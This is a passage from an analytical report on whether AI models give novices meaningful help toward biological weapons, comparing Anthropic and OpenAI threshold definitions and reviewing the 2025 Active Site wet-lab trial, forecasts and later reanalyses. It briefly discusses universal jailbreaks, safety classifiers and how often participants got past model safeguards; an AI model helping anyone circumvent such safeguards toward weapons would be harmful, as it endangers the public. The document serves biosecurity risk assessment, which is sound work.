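| Anthropic, October 2024 (later called CBRN-3) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
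| Anthropic, March 2025 (CBRN-4) | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantially improve their ability to develop such weapons | None in the main table |
| Anthropic, February 2026 (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background | Significantly help them make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | None in the main table |
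| Anthropic, February 2026 (CB-2) | Attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Significantly help them do the same with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | None in the main table |
| Anthropic, May 2026 (CB-2) | A well-resourced team | Replace a world-leading specialist through the whole design and use of a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |
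| OpenAI, December 2023 (High) | Experts, or people with basic training in the field | Enable experts to develop a new kind of threat, or people with basic training to create any threat | Existing resources such as the internet and textbooks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (High) | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Give meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |

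Anthropic's 2023 threshold was based on the risk of a catastrophe, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, regardless of whom the model helped. A model that helped only trained virologists or only made attacks cheaper could have met it. Tests of a model can't determine whether it has crossed such a threshold, because the risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack.

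In the same document, Anthropic described a kind of experiment that Amodei had not proposed to the Senate. Groups of people with about as much expertise as real attackers would work with or without a model, and the company would measure the difference in their success. Anthropic suggested this as a possible check on models with their safeguards on, so finding no difference might have meant that the safeguards worked, and would have shown little about what the model could do without them.

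The 2024 version replaced a question about risk with one about ability. An appendix added that the people in question would have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. The test became harder to meet in one respect, because help for experts no longer counted, and easier in another, because the weapon no longer had to be able to cause a catastrophe. The long time limit also makes a finding of uplift more likely, since it gives a model more chances to help. On the whole this was an improvement, because researchers can measure ability by recruiting science graduates and counting how many succeed, but they can't measure risk so directly.

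The new definition was still vague in places. In its main table, Anthropic required help to make or obtain a weapon "and" deploy it, but the appendix wording was "obtaining, producing, or deploying", so help with one stage might be enough. The company admitted that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold and that the comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice. It kept a list of the abilities that would lead it to act, which it planned to share with government AI institutes and other companies. Because the list was private, outsiders could not tell which result would meet the definition. Anthropic's list of the most notable changes covered autonomous AI and AI research, but not the new wording on who would count as a potential attacker.

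Version 3.0 made the lower threshold harder to meet on paper, because the weapon again had to have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The word "catastrophic" may also have come to mean something larger. The 2023 policy had referred to thousands of deaths, but Anthropic now used "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of the world's basic systems. The change relaxed nothing in practice, because the company already had ASL-3 safeguards in place and promised to maintain or improve them. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, which left outsiders with even less to check.

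The higher threshold changed more. At first it concerned state programmes. Version 3.0 made it easier to meet by extending it to any capable team, but harder by requiring a weapon far worse than COVID-19. The May 2026 revision lowered the required harm to that of a weapon comparable to COVID-19, but greatly raised the amount of help required. A model now has to do the work of one of a few hundred leading specialists, from designing the agent to spreading it, for a team that might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top universities. Saving such a team six months of work could well have counted as significant help in February, but it would not meet the May definition if the team still had to hire the specialist.

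OpenAI revised its framework in a similar way. Under the 2023 framework, a model could be rated High for helping experts develop a new threat or for helping people with an introductory education create any threat. The 2025 framework dropped the expert criterion from High and kept a related one for its top level, "Critical". A model that helped only experts develop a new threat could therefore have been rated High in 2024 but not in 2025. The 2023 framework also barred OpenAI from releasing a model that remained at High after safeguards were added, while the 2025 framework allows the release of a High model if its safeguards are good enough.

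The 2025 text compares models with the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. This older baseline makes the threshold easier to meet. In a hypothetical example, 10% of novices succeed at a task with the tools of 2021, 20% with the best chatbot of 2023 and 22% with a new model. The new model has more than doubled their chances compared with 2021, but raised them by only a tenth compared with 2023. A company that wants to measure the total danger AI has created has good reason to use the older date. If it compared each model only with the one before, small increases could add up to a large danger that no single release had caused.

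Anthropic made a similar point in 2023, when it excluded other advanced AI systems from its baseline so that a company could not justify a dangerous model by pointing to another company's. Yet for CB-2 it now compares a model with a world that already has the best AI of 2023, so it does not count whatever GPT-4 and its contemporaries contributed. The choice of baseline also affects how well a laboratory trial can test a threshold, because the participants without AI use the internet as it is when the trial takes place. If the internet has become more useful since 2021 or 2023, the trial will find less uplift than the company's definition would count, and a null result will be weaker evidence that the model is below the threshold.

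### The "cannot rule out" standard

In October 2024 Anthropic also reversed the burden of proof. Under its first policy, from 2023, the company would pause and investigate if a model triggered tests designed as early warnings. Under the new policy, staff had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If they could not, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed" it.

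Version 2.2 divided this case into four parts. Staff had to identify the most likely and most serious ways to misuse the model, and run tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. They had to show that people with an attacker's resources could not get enough useful help even from a copy without safety training. They also had to estimate how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. A footnote warned that models might spend a long period "not demonstrably close" to a threshold while the company still could not rule out the risk. Version 2.2 took effect eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4, but the basic rule was already seven months old. The only change listed in the new version concerned theft by insiders.

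On 22 May 2025 Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4. In a statement that Ho and Berg quote, it called the model's ASL-3 safeguards a "precautionary and provisional action", taken because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". The company had planned several layers of protection, including software that screens questions and answers as they appear, later checks for suspicious conversations, and tighter security around the model's weights. It was most worried about a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets past a model's refusals on almost any subject, because many people could use one at once.

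The case for acting on doubt depends on comparing the cost of unnecessary safeguards with the harm from lacking necessary ones. Suppose that safeguards cost $10 million a year and would prevent $1 billion in expected harm each year if the model is dangerous. They are then worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. A company that puts this chance at 20% might lower it to 10% after a trial with a null result. It would be right both to lower its estimate and to keep the safeguards, because 10% is still above 1%. Keeping a precaution after a null result therefore doesn't prove that a company has refused to update its estimate.

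Anthropic wanted to finish testing a model and reach a decision within about a month, which is too short for a large laboratory trial. Waiting for firm evidence would have meant delaying the model or releasing it without protection. Amodei had made his 2023 forecast conditional on a lack of guardrails, so adding them when the danger seemed close was consistent with what he had said.

Critics can object that doubt about a complicated danger never fully goes away, so no result could show that the safeguards were unnecessary. The planning trial partly supports this objection, because the result was within the limit Anthropic had set and the company still did not clear the model. Its caution was reasonable, since the trial was small and other results were worrying. But the number Anthropic published was not enough to work out beforehand which score would have cleared the model.

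The objection goes too far if it means that the rule could never clear a model. When Version 2.2 took effect, all of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2, including ones it had tested under the 2024 rule. By 2025, however, the models had become too knowledgeable for written tests to clear them. After that, only other kinds of evidence could have done so, such as a trial in which people using a knowledgeable model still failed at the laboratory work.

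In 2023 Anthropic wrote that a model might return to ASL-2 if defences against biological attacks improved, or if dangerous information became more widely available from sources other than language models. It called the safeguards of May 2025 "provisional", which also implied that it might lift them. By February 2026, however, it was promising to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time", which made the provisional step permanent. The new promise did not depend on any finding about novices.

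None of this makes the safeguards a mistake. The company could answer most of the objection by naming a result that would change its mind, as Righetti did by setting a figure in advance.

### The system cards of 2026

By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was making a stronger claim about the lower threshold, CB-1. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of online notes on the company's policy, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" it. This means the company thought the model probably could give people with a basic technical background significant help towards a weapon, not just that the danger couldn't be ruled out. A good trial in which science graduates got nothing from the model would therefore be direct evidence against the claim.

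According to the notes, the assessment is based partly on the model's ability to give specific, practical information that saves even experts a lot of time. That is relevant, but CB-1 is about non-experts, and saving experts time does not necessarily remove a barrier for anyone else. Evidence from experts would have fitted Anthropic's 2023 threshold better, because that threshold included help to anyone.

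Anthropic announced the new wording of the CB-2 threshold in its public list of updates, with a marked-up copy of the text, and wrote that it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, however, it described the new wording as a clarification and not a substantive revision, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. "Clarification" is too mild a word, because the new definition replaces significant help with the ability to stand in for a leading specialist and also lowers the scale of harm. The same model could therefore meet one version of the threshold but not the other.

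OpenAI expressed uncertainty in its GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 rather than making such a claim, and allowed that laboratory studies could change its assessment.

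## The 2025 wet-lab trial and the forecasts made before its results

The largest laboratory study of AI uplift so far took place in the summer of 2025, as Amodei's two-to-three-year window opened. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. About half could use the internet and the best AI models of the day, and the rest could use only the internet. The two groups did about equally well on the main measure, which surprised most of the experts who had forecast the results.

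### How the trial worked

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people from the Boston area with no more than two weeks' practice in the relevant techniques. Four in five were undergraduates. Half studied a biological science, and about a third studied another science, engineering or mathematics. They were novices at lab work, but many knew some biology, much like the people with a "basic technical background" in the AI companies' thresholds.

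An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. GPT-5 became available two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, which were one of the main guardrails on which Amodei's written warning depended. The tasks were also harmless, so the models were unlikely to refuse them anyway.

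The internet group could use search engines, scientific papers, online textbooks and videos, and could read discussion forums but not post questions. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they learned which group they were in.

The trial had five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and multiplying, to assemble pieces of DNA into a given design, and to produce a harmless virus that cannot replicate on its own. The last was to measure a quantity of RNA. For each task, participants got a goal and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged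 the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of people completing all three core tasks, before participants started work. They later lowered the amount of virus that counted as a success and switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before finding out who was in which group, so they could not have chosen them to favour one side.

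The trial was not entirely independent of the AI industry. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies helped with it, and the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies, was one of its funders. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design or conduct of the study. But the Forum had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication, so some people close to the industry may have known the result before it came out in February 2026.

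### What the participants achieved

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The table combines the success rates from Active Site's summary with the statistical tests from the paper. The last column gives the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Chance if AI made no difference |
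|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 33% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 6% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 75% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 19% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 29% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 76% |

The main result is close to a tie. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have been ahead.

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, which the AI group achieved about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, and chance alone would produce a lead that large only 2.5% of the time. That would be statistically significant by itself, but Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks in addition to the main measure. The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI had used in 2024,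 would require a figure below 1.25%. Hong and colleagues made no correction, arguing that each task tests a different skill. The finding is plausible but needs a second trial.

The AI group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step, and the exception was the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's summary gives 16 out of 17, apparently counting only the core tasks.) The steps are not independent, because people reach a later step only by getting through the earlier ones, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead. In a separate analysis that counted only the furthest step each person reached, the estimated probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

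Many of those steps come early, such as starting a task or requesting materials. Getting more people started would matter if they went on to finish with more time, but the trial can't show whether they would have.

### How large an effect the trial could have found

Hong and colleagues had planned for a much larger difference. From pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would give them a 90% chance of a significant result. But the tasks proved harder than expected, and so few people in either group finished that the trial was much less able to detect a difference.

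Five people in the internet group finished, so the difference would have been statistically significant if at least 13 people in the AI group, or 17%, had finished. The trial could reliably detect only a larger true effect, because chance can push a group's result below its true rate. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6%, AI would have had to raise success to about 21%, more than three times as high, for the trial to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

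Hong and colleagues did their own calculation using odds, the number of people who succeed for each one who fails. They estimated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, to a success rate of about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. A direct calculation with the test they used gives a lower chance of detecting a tripling, closer to 60%. By either calculation, the trial would probably have missed a doubling.

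The odds rule from the first section shows how much a null result like this should lower someone's estimate. A person who gave a 50% chance to the claim that AI raised the success rate to 21%, with no effect as the alternative, should drop to about 17%. A person who gave the same chance to the claim that AI doubled the success rate should drop to about 40%. Both should go somewhat lower, because these figures account only for the lack of a large enough advantage in the AI group, which did slightly worse than the group without AI.

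The confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate ran from a reduction of 9.9 percentage points to an increase of 6.9. Righetti, later one of the trial's two senior authors, had proposed in 2025 that a rise of 10 points among science graduates would signal a serious increase in risk. The whole interval is below that figure, but his proposal concerned a virus as complex as influenza, which is harder to make than the one in the trial, and most participants had not yet graduated.

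Expressed as a ratio, the same results rule out much less. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A doubling is well inside that range, and the 2.53-fold gain that Anthropic had found in its trial of attack planning is just inside it. The laboratory trial therefore neither contradicts nor supports Anthropic's ratio.

A doubling from 6.6% to 13% might matter little or a great deal to a government, depending on how many people would try. The trial provides a baseline for that calculation. In a post for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Righetti wrote that experts had disagreed widely about how much novices could do without AI. The 6.6% rate is evidence on this point, although the participants had all their equipment supplied.

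### The estimate of 1.4-fold uplift

Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a further analysis after the trial. They used a Bayesian model, which starts from loose assumptions about what is plausible and updates them with the data. The model also allows for differences in participants' skill. It produced two estimates of uplift, which people quoting the trial can easily confuse.

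| What the ratio describes | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Observed success at all three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Modelled success at all three core tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Modelled success at a "typical" further task | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The paper's summary gives the last of these, a prediction about a hypothetical task of the same general kind. Active Site's post gives the rounded interval for the three core tasks, 0.69 to 2.4. The upper limit of 2.62 appears twice in the table by coincidence. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, describes the 1.4-fold figure as an improvement in step-by-step progress, but Hong and colleagues measured step-by-step progress in a separate analysis.

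The model's estimate is above one, although the observed ratio is below one, because the model also uses results from the individual tasks, most of which went better with AI. This approach is reasonable if AI helps about equally with each task, but less reasonable if AI helps people grow cells while giving them poor advice on assembling DNA, because a person who fails at either task can't complete the sequence. Hong and colleagues also hadn't registered this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

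The registered test did not demonstrate an effect, but the model still provides the best available estimates of how large the effect probably was. It gives a 78% probability that AI improved people's chances of completing the core tasks by any amount. The interval around the estimated 1.4-fold gain includes the possibility of no gain, so the data don't establish that AI produced a gain of that size, or that it was useless to novices.

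### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, respectively. If the forecasters had been right about both groups, the trial would have had roughly a 70% chance of finding a significant difference between them.

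Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, followed by biosecurity experts. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The institute considers this order robust because it recurred in more than three-quarters of random resamples of the forecasters. But the groups were small, and none of the differences the institute tested between groups was statistically significant.

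The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate novices, with or without AI. Their two medians imply a gain of a third from AI, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed. Still, the virologists, who knew the work best, expected the smallest proportional gain and came closer to what happened. The survey therefore gives little reason to trust forecasters over virologists about what AI adds.

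For the whole group, the median forecasts implied that AI would add 15 percentage points to the success rate, multiplying it by 2.25. The trial's confidence intervals exclude the 15-point increase but not the 2.25 ratio. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would finish with AI, but they may have been right about how many times more likely AI makes a novice to succeed.

Participants in the institute's earlier survey had made the opposite error about a written virology test, so the two sets of forecasts together don't show that experts generally overestimate or underestimate what AI can do.

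The institute also asked about the risk that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

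These changes are small, and the estimates are rough. Before the result, the middle half of the forecasters' estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. A footnote seems to give the original median for all 77 forecasters as 0.2%, although the main text gives 0.3%. The direction of the change is clearer than its size, because nearly three times as many forecasters lowered their estimates as raised them. This is what one would expect if they thought the trial was relevant to the danger.

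The forecasters also said in advance how other results would change their estimates. If a future trial found that 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks and only 5% of those without it did, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Answers like these let others check later whether forecasters revised their estimates as they said they would.

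### The Los Alamos pilot

In the small trial at Los Alamos, by contrast, three of five people with AI had finished on the first attempt, compared with one of five without. Romero-Severson and colleagues let those who failed try again, and one more person in each group succeeded, bringing the totals to four of five with AI and two of five without. (The paper reports three of five for the group without AI, but its own counts give two.) If AI made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would still occur by chance about 26% of the time.

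The apparent threefold advantage with AI came mainly from the second of the three days, which nine people reached on their first attempt. All five people with AI and four of the five without it got through the first day. Three of the five with AI then got through the second, compared with one of the four without it, and everyone who reached the third day finished.

The pilot is consistent with Active Site's result, but it would be consistent with almost any result. Anthropic also ran a laboratory study with eight people in 2025 and found no evidence of uplift, according to a table of earlier research in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Active Site's trial was the first large randomised trial to test uplift in a wet lab. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* called it the first randomised one, but the Los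 Alamos pilot was also randomised, and its paper appeared two months earlier.

Comparing the two also shows how hard it is to choose a suitable task. Romero-Severson and colleagues thought theirs was too easy, and recommended one that hardly anybody could complete without AI. Active Site's core tasks nearly met that description. Such a task can reveal a large effect with few finishers. If nobody in the internet group had finished, five finishers with AI would have been enough for statistical significance. But a modest effect is hard to detect this way, because multiplying a very small success rate by 1.4 adds hardly any finishers. Measuring a modest effect requires an easier task or many more participants.

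### A fourfold gain on written tasks

Eight days after Active Site's paper, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) published a much more alarming result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. The researchers, most of them from Scale AI and SecureBio, reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

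The 4.16 is a ratio of odds, meaning the number of right answers per wrong answer. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, repeats 4.16 as though it were the gain in accuracy. The effect is large by either measure, and much too large to be due to chance.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28% and those without it scored 5%, while experts had averaged 22%. Novices with AI also outscored experts on a test about human pathogens, 41% to 31%, but scored lower on a test of molecular biology, 25% to 33%. These comparisons may overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as having ample time.

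Models working alone usually scored higher than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, nearly twice as much as novices with AI. A novice could therefore do well by submitting what the model wrote, and the longer, more structured answers in the AI group suggest that many did this. This is real uplift for an attacker who needs an answer, but it is a poor guide to what the same person could do at a laboratory bench.

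Only ten of the 57 participants had no scientific background. They answered all six sets of multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, did the two sets that involved longer computer work. Testing each person with and without AI is efficient because it cancels out differences in ability, but ten people are still a narrow basis for a claim about novices in general.

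*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with the help of several chatbots, includes the fair criticisms that 17% is still a low score and that only one set of problems, Long-Form Virology, was sensitive enough to be likely to trigger a model's safeguards. Zhang and colleagues had reported as their most striking finding that 89.6% of people with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. If most questions contained nothing for the safeguards to block, that figure is weak evidence of how well they work.

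Long-Form Virology was also the only set on which AI brought no gain. People with AI scored 53%, and those without it scored 58%. This result is weak evidence in either direction, although the post treats it as a serious weakness. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper for the problem, which left AI less to add. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer.

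The post goes too far in dismissing the other problems as benign. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical troubleshooting, which is close to the kind of knowledge Amodei had said AI might supply. The study supports him on this narrower point, because novices with AI gave correct answers that they could seldom find on the internet.

Active Site's trial and this study used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better AI can't explain the difference between their results. The participants and scoring differed, but the most obvious difference is that Active Site's participants did laboratory work instead of answering questions. *From Protocol to Pipette* concludes that AI is removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. It adds that an attacker might avoid the physical ones by having AI design an experiment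 and getting trained staff or an automated laboratory to carry it out, which neither study tested.

Together, the two results fit Amodei's claim about missing knowledge better than they fit his conclusion that many more people would gain the technical capability for an attack. By the summer of 2025, models were supplying novices with some of that missing knowledge, but nobody had shown that this made novices much more capable in a laboratory.

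### Waiting for a repeat with newer models

The trial tested models from the start of the 2023 window. Its results are good evidence against the earliest version of Amodei's warning, in which the danger might have arrived in 2024 or 2025, if the danger meant a large increase in what novices could do. They can't show whether the models of July 2026 had reached that point. Four new leading models came out during the trial, according to Righetti, and many more followed.

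He proposed running such trials about twice a year. Active Site's trial had cost $1.9 million, but he thought money was less of an obstacle than finding people able to organise the work, which had taken four people more than a year. He added that most of the costs are fixed, so it is fairly easy to give participants another model once a trial is under way.

No repeat of the trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by November 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September, still relied on Active Site's trial for its account of what AI adds in the laboratory. The closest thing to an update came from SecureBio and RAND, which re-examined participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that 2025 models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. That is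 a reason to expect a better result from a new trial, but more accurate advice may not lead more people to finish the laboratory work.

Reflection, which makes the Beam model, ran its own trial in 2026. Novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, another company's model, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, but did no laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model gave novices material help. But a comparison between two models can't by itself show whether either is better than a search engine, and the report acknowledges that the sample was small and included a significant outlier. Reflection says it is also in the early stages of laboratory trials.

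Forecasters who had learned the 2025 result did not expect a new trial to produce a very different one. Their median forecast was that 7% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat using 2026 models, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. Half of them put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%, so a success rate of 20% would surprise them as much as the first trial's result did.

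## How the null result was explained and where the claims moved in 2026

After Hong and colleagues published the Active Site trial in February 2026, readers who accepted its numbers disagreed about what explained them. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some thought the near tie confirmed that biology depends on practical skill, while others thought the models of mid-2025 had not been good enough to help. Only the second group has reason to expect a different result from a repeat with better models, because better advice doesn't give a novice manual skill. That year, AI companies and biosecurity researchers shifted more of their attention from novices with chatbots to trained people and to AI systems that can operate scientific software.

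### Why the trial might have understated the help from AI

Some participants probably got less out of the models than they could have. In his post for METR, Righetti noted that 40% never uploaded an image, although the models could examine photographs and might have helped work out why an experiment had failed. He added that more data would be needed to know whether images help. The Los Alamos pilot gives some reason for doubt, since the version of ChatGPT that could process images kept telling volunteers to press a button that did not exist.

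It also isn't clear that a trial should correct for participants using the model poorly. Active Site wanted to know what novices could do with a model, and it had already given everyone four hours of training. An attacker with no laboratory experience might be just as slow to think of sending a photograph. The explanation would be more convincing if somebody tested it, for instance by showing half of an AI group how to use photographs of failed experiments and comparing the two halves.

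The volunteers may also have been less determined than an attacker. Active Site paid them by the hour, so they lost little by failing. Ho and Berg had raised this problem before the result was known. But both groups had the same incentives, so low motivation would have reduced both success rates. It would have hidden a benefit from AI only if determined people gain more from a model than from the internet, and the trial shows little sign of this. In growing cells, the AI group led by 17 percentage points among people who attended nearly all the sessions and by 14 points among all participants. Attendance is a crude measure of determination, though, and offering a large bonus for finishing would be a better test.

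Other conditions made the work harder or easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site said in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that it had deliberately made the conditions very challenging for novices, who had to work without instructions. But it also gave them a fully equipped laboratory, and they did not need to hide their work. Righetti wrote that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside the laboratory.

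By February 2026 the models in the trial were also out of date. Righetti said that AI companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, whereas a careful trial can take many weeks to run and much longer to prepare. This is a real difficulty, but it applies to every trial of this length, and someone who relies on it alone could dismiss one null result after another. Righetti proposed running trials regularly alongside the quicker tests that companies do before each release. He also suggested a continuous trial that would keep recruiting people as new models appeared. He limited the proposal to models whose weights the company keeps private, because it can still tighten their safeguards after release if a later trial finds a problem.

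Active Site said the result gave "some confidence there was not a large effect", but it put some weight on partial progress. It saw signs that AI modestly helped people with individual tasks, which they sometimes completed earlier or in fewer attempts. Completing most of the steps doesn't produce a virus, so this progress matters only if it leads to more people finishing. That might happen over a longer period than the trial's eight weeks, and Anthropic's 2024 threshold allowed a would-be attacker up to a year. A longer trial could settle the point by letting people continue until they finished or gave up.

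Despite these points, Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, wrote that the result suggested the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had thought from benchmark scores alone, and that it had led several people to lower their estimates somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's answers.

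Righetti also wrote that if trials understate what people could do in the real world, "they cannot be the sole basis for risk assessment." People may take time to learn to use a model well, and outsiders may take months to build software that makes it more useful. He therefore advised companies to prepare safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones also take months to develop. This is reasonable, but a trial that finds a large effect among people with a free laboratory can't settle the matter alone either. Righetti thought that with a baseline for novices now established, governments would better understand what it meant if a later trial found that AI added, say, 15 percentage points.

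### What participants did with the models' advice

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, published the most detailed evidence on why AI had not helped more. They reconstructed participants' work from the trial's records, conversations with the models and laboratory notebooks. They began with the DNA task, in which 16% of the AI group had succeeded. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. The researchers picked this step because nobody could succeed without it, the notebooks made it fairly easy to check, and a model with enough context should have been able to get it right.

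| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Joined the trial | 77 |
| Asked for materials | 60 |
| Asked for materials that included the right ones | 56 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as making the right choice. Only 21% of them succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

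Rodriguez and colleagues described 41% as an upper bound on the success rate at the bench, acknowledging that people who used the wrong materials might have failed even with the right ones. The 29 who chose the right materials may also have been more careful or more able than the rest, so their success rate may be a poor guide to how the others would have done with better advice.

By a rough calculation, if all 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials had made a workable choice, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA. That is 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the internet group. The effect on the trial's main measure, completing all three core tasks, would still have been limited, because only 14 of the 77 people in the AI group (18%) produced the virus.

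The models seem to have caused at least some of the wrong choices. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, said in the Hindustan Times article that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models were also much worse at handling badly written questions. This connects the models' weaknesses with users' lack of skill as explanations for the null result, since skill with chatbots matters less if the model can give a good answer to a poor question.

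Bad advice from AI can't be the whole explanation, because the internet group had no chatbot and still assembled DNA only about as often as the AI group. If people without AI had made the right choice much more often, they should also have succeeded more often, unless they were worse at the bench work. Probably many people in both groups chose wrongly. The reanalysis therefore does more to explain why AI gave its users no advantage at a step where it should have been useful than why so few people finished. It also explains little about steps that depend on observation and manual skill.

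Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that trials with more advanced models "could find greater uplift". No trial result could contradict this, since even a finding of no uplift is consistent with "could". Their explanation for the null result is easier to test. If wrong choices held the AI group back, and 2026 models no longer lead people into them, far more than 29 in 60 people should make a workable choice when the same task is repeated, and more of the AI group should succeed as a result.

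Either expectation could be wrong. People might choose correctly and still fail as often as before, which would be strong evidence that a lack of hands-on skill is the obstacle. Or they might keep choosing badly, which would suggest that novices can't use a model's better advice.

A repeat would need more people than the original trial. If the true success rates at the DNA task were 32% with AI and 18% without, a trial with about 77 people in each group and a standard two-sided test would find a significant difference only about half the time. With about 150 in each group, it would find one 80% of the time. It would also be useful to ask the forecasters who expected just 7% of the AI group to complete all the core tasks with 2026 models again, because they answered before Rodriguez and colleagues published their recount.

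### The argument over hands-on skill

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI argues that finding instructions was never the hard part of making a biological weapon. Published methods have existed for decades, and language models only make them quicker to find. She writes that people learn biology by apprenticeship, as they do plumbing or surgery, watching someone else and then failing many times under supervision. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to move a small amount of liquid correctly. Written instructions to do it gently can't convey how gently, and a beginner who gets it wrong may not find out why for weeks, if ever.

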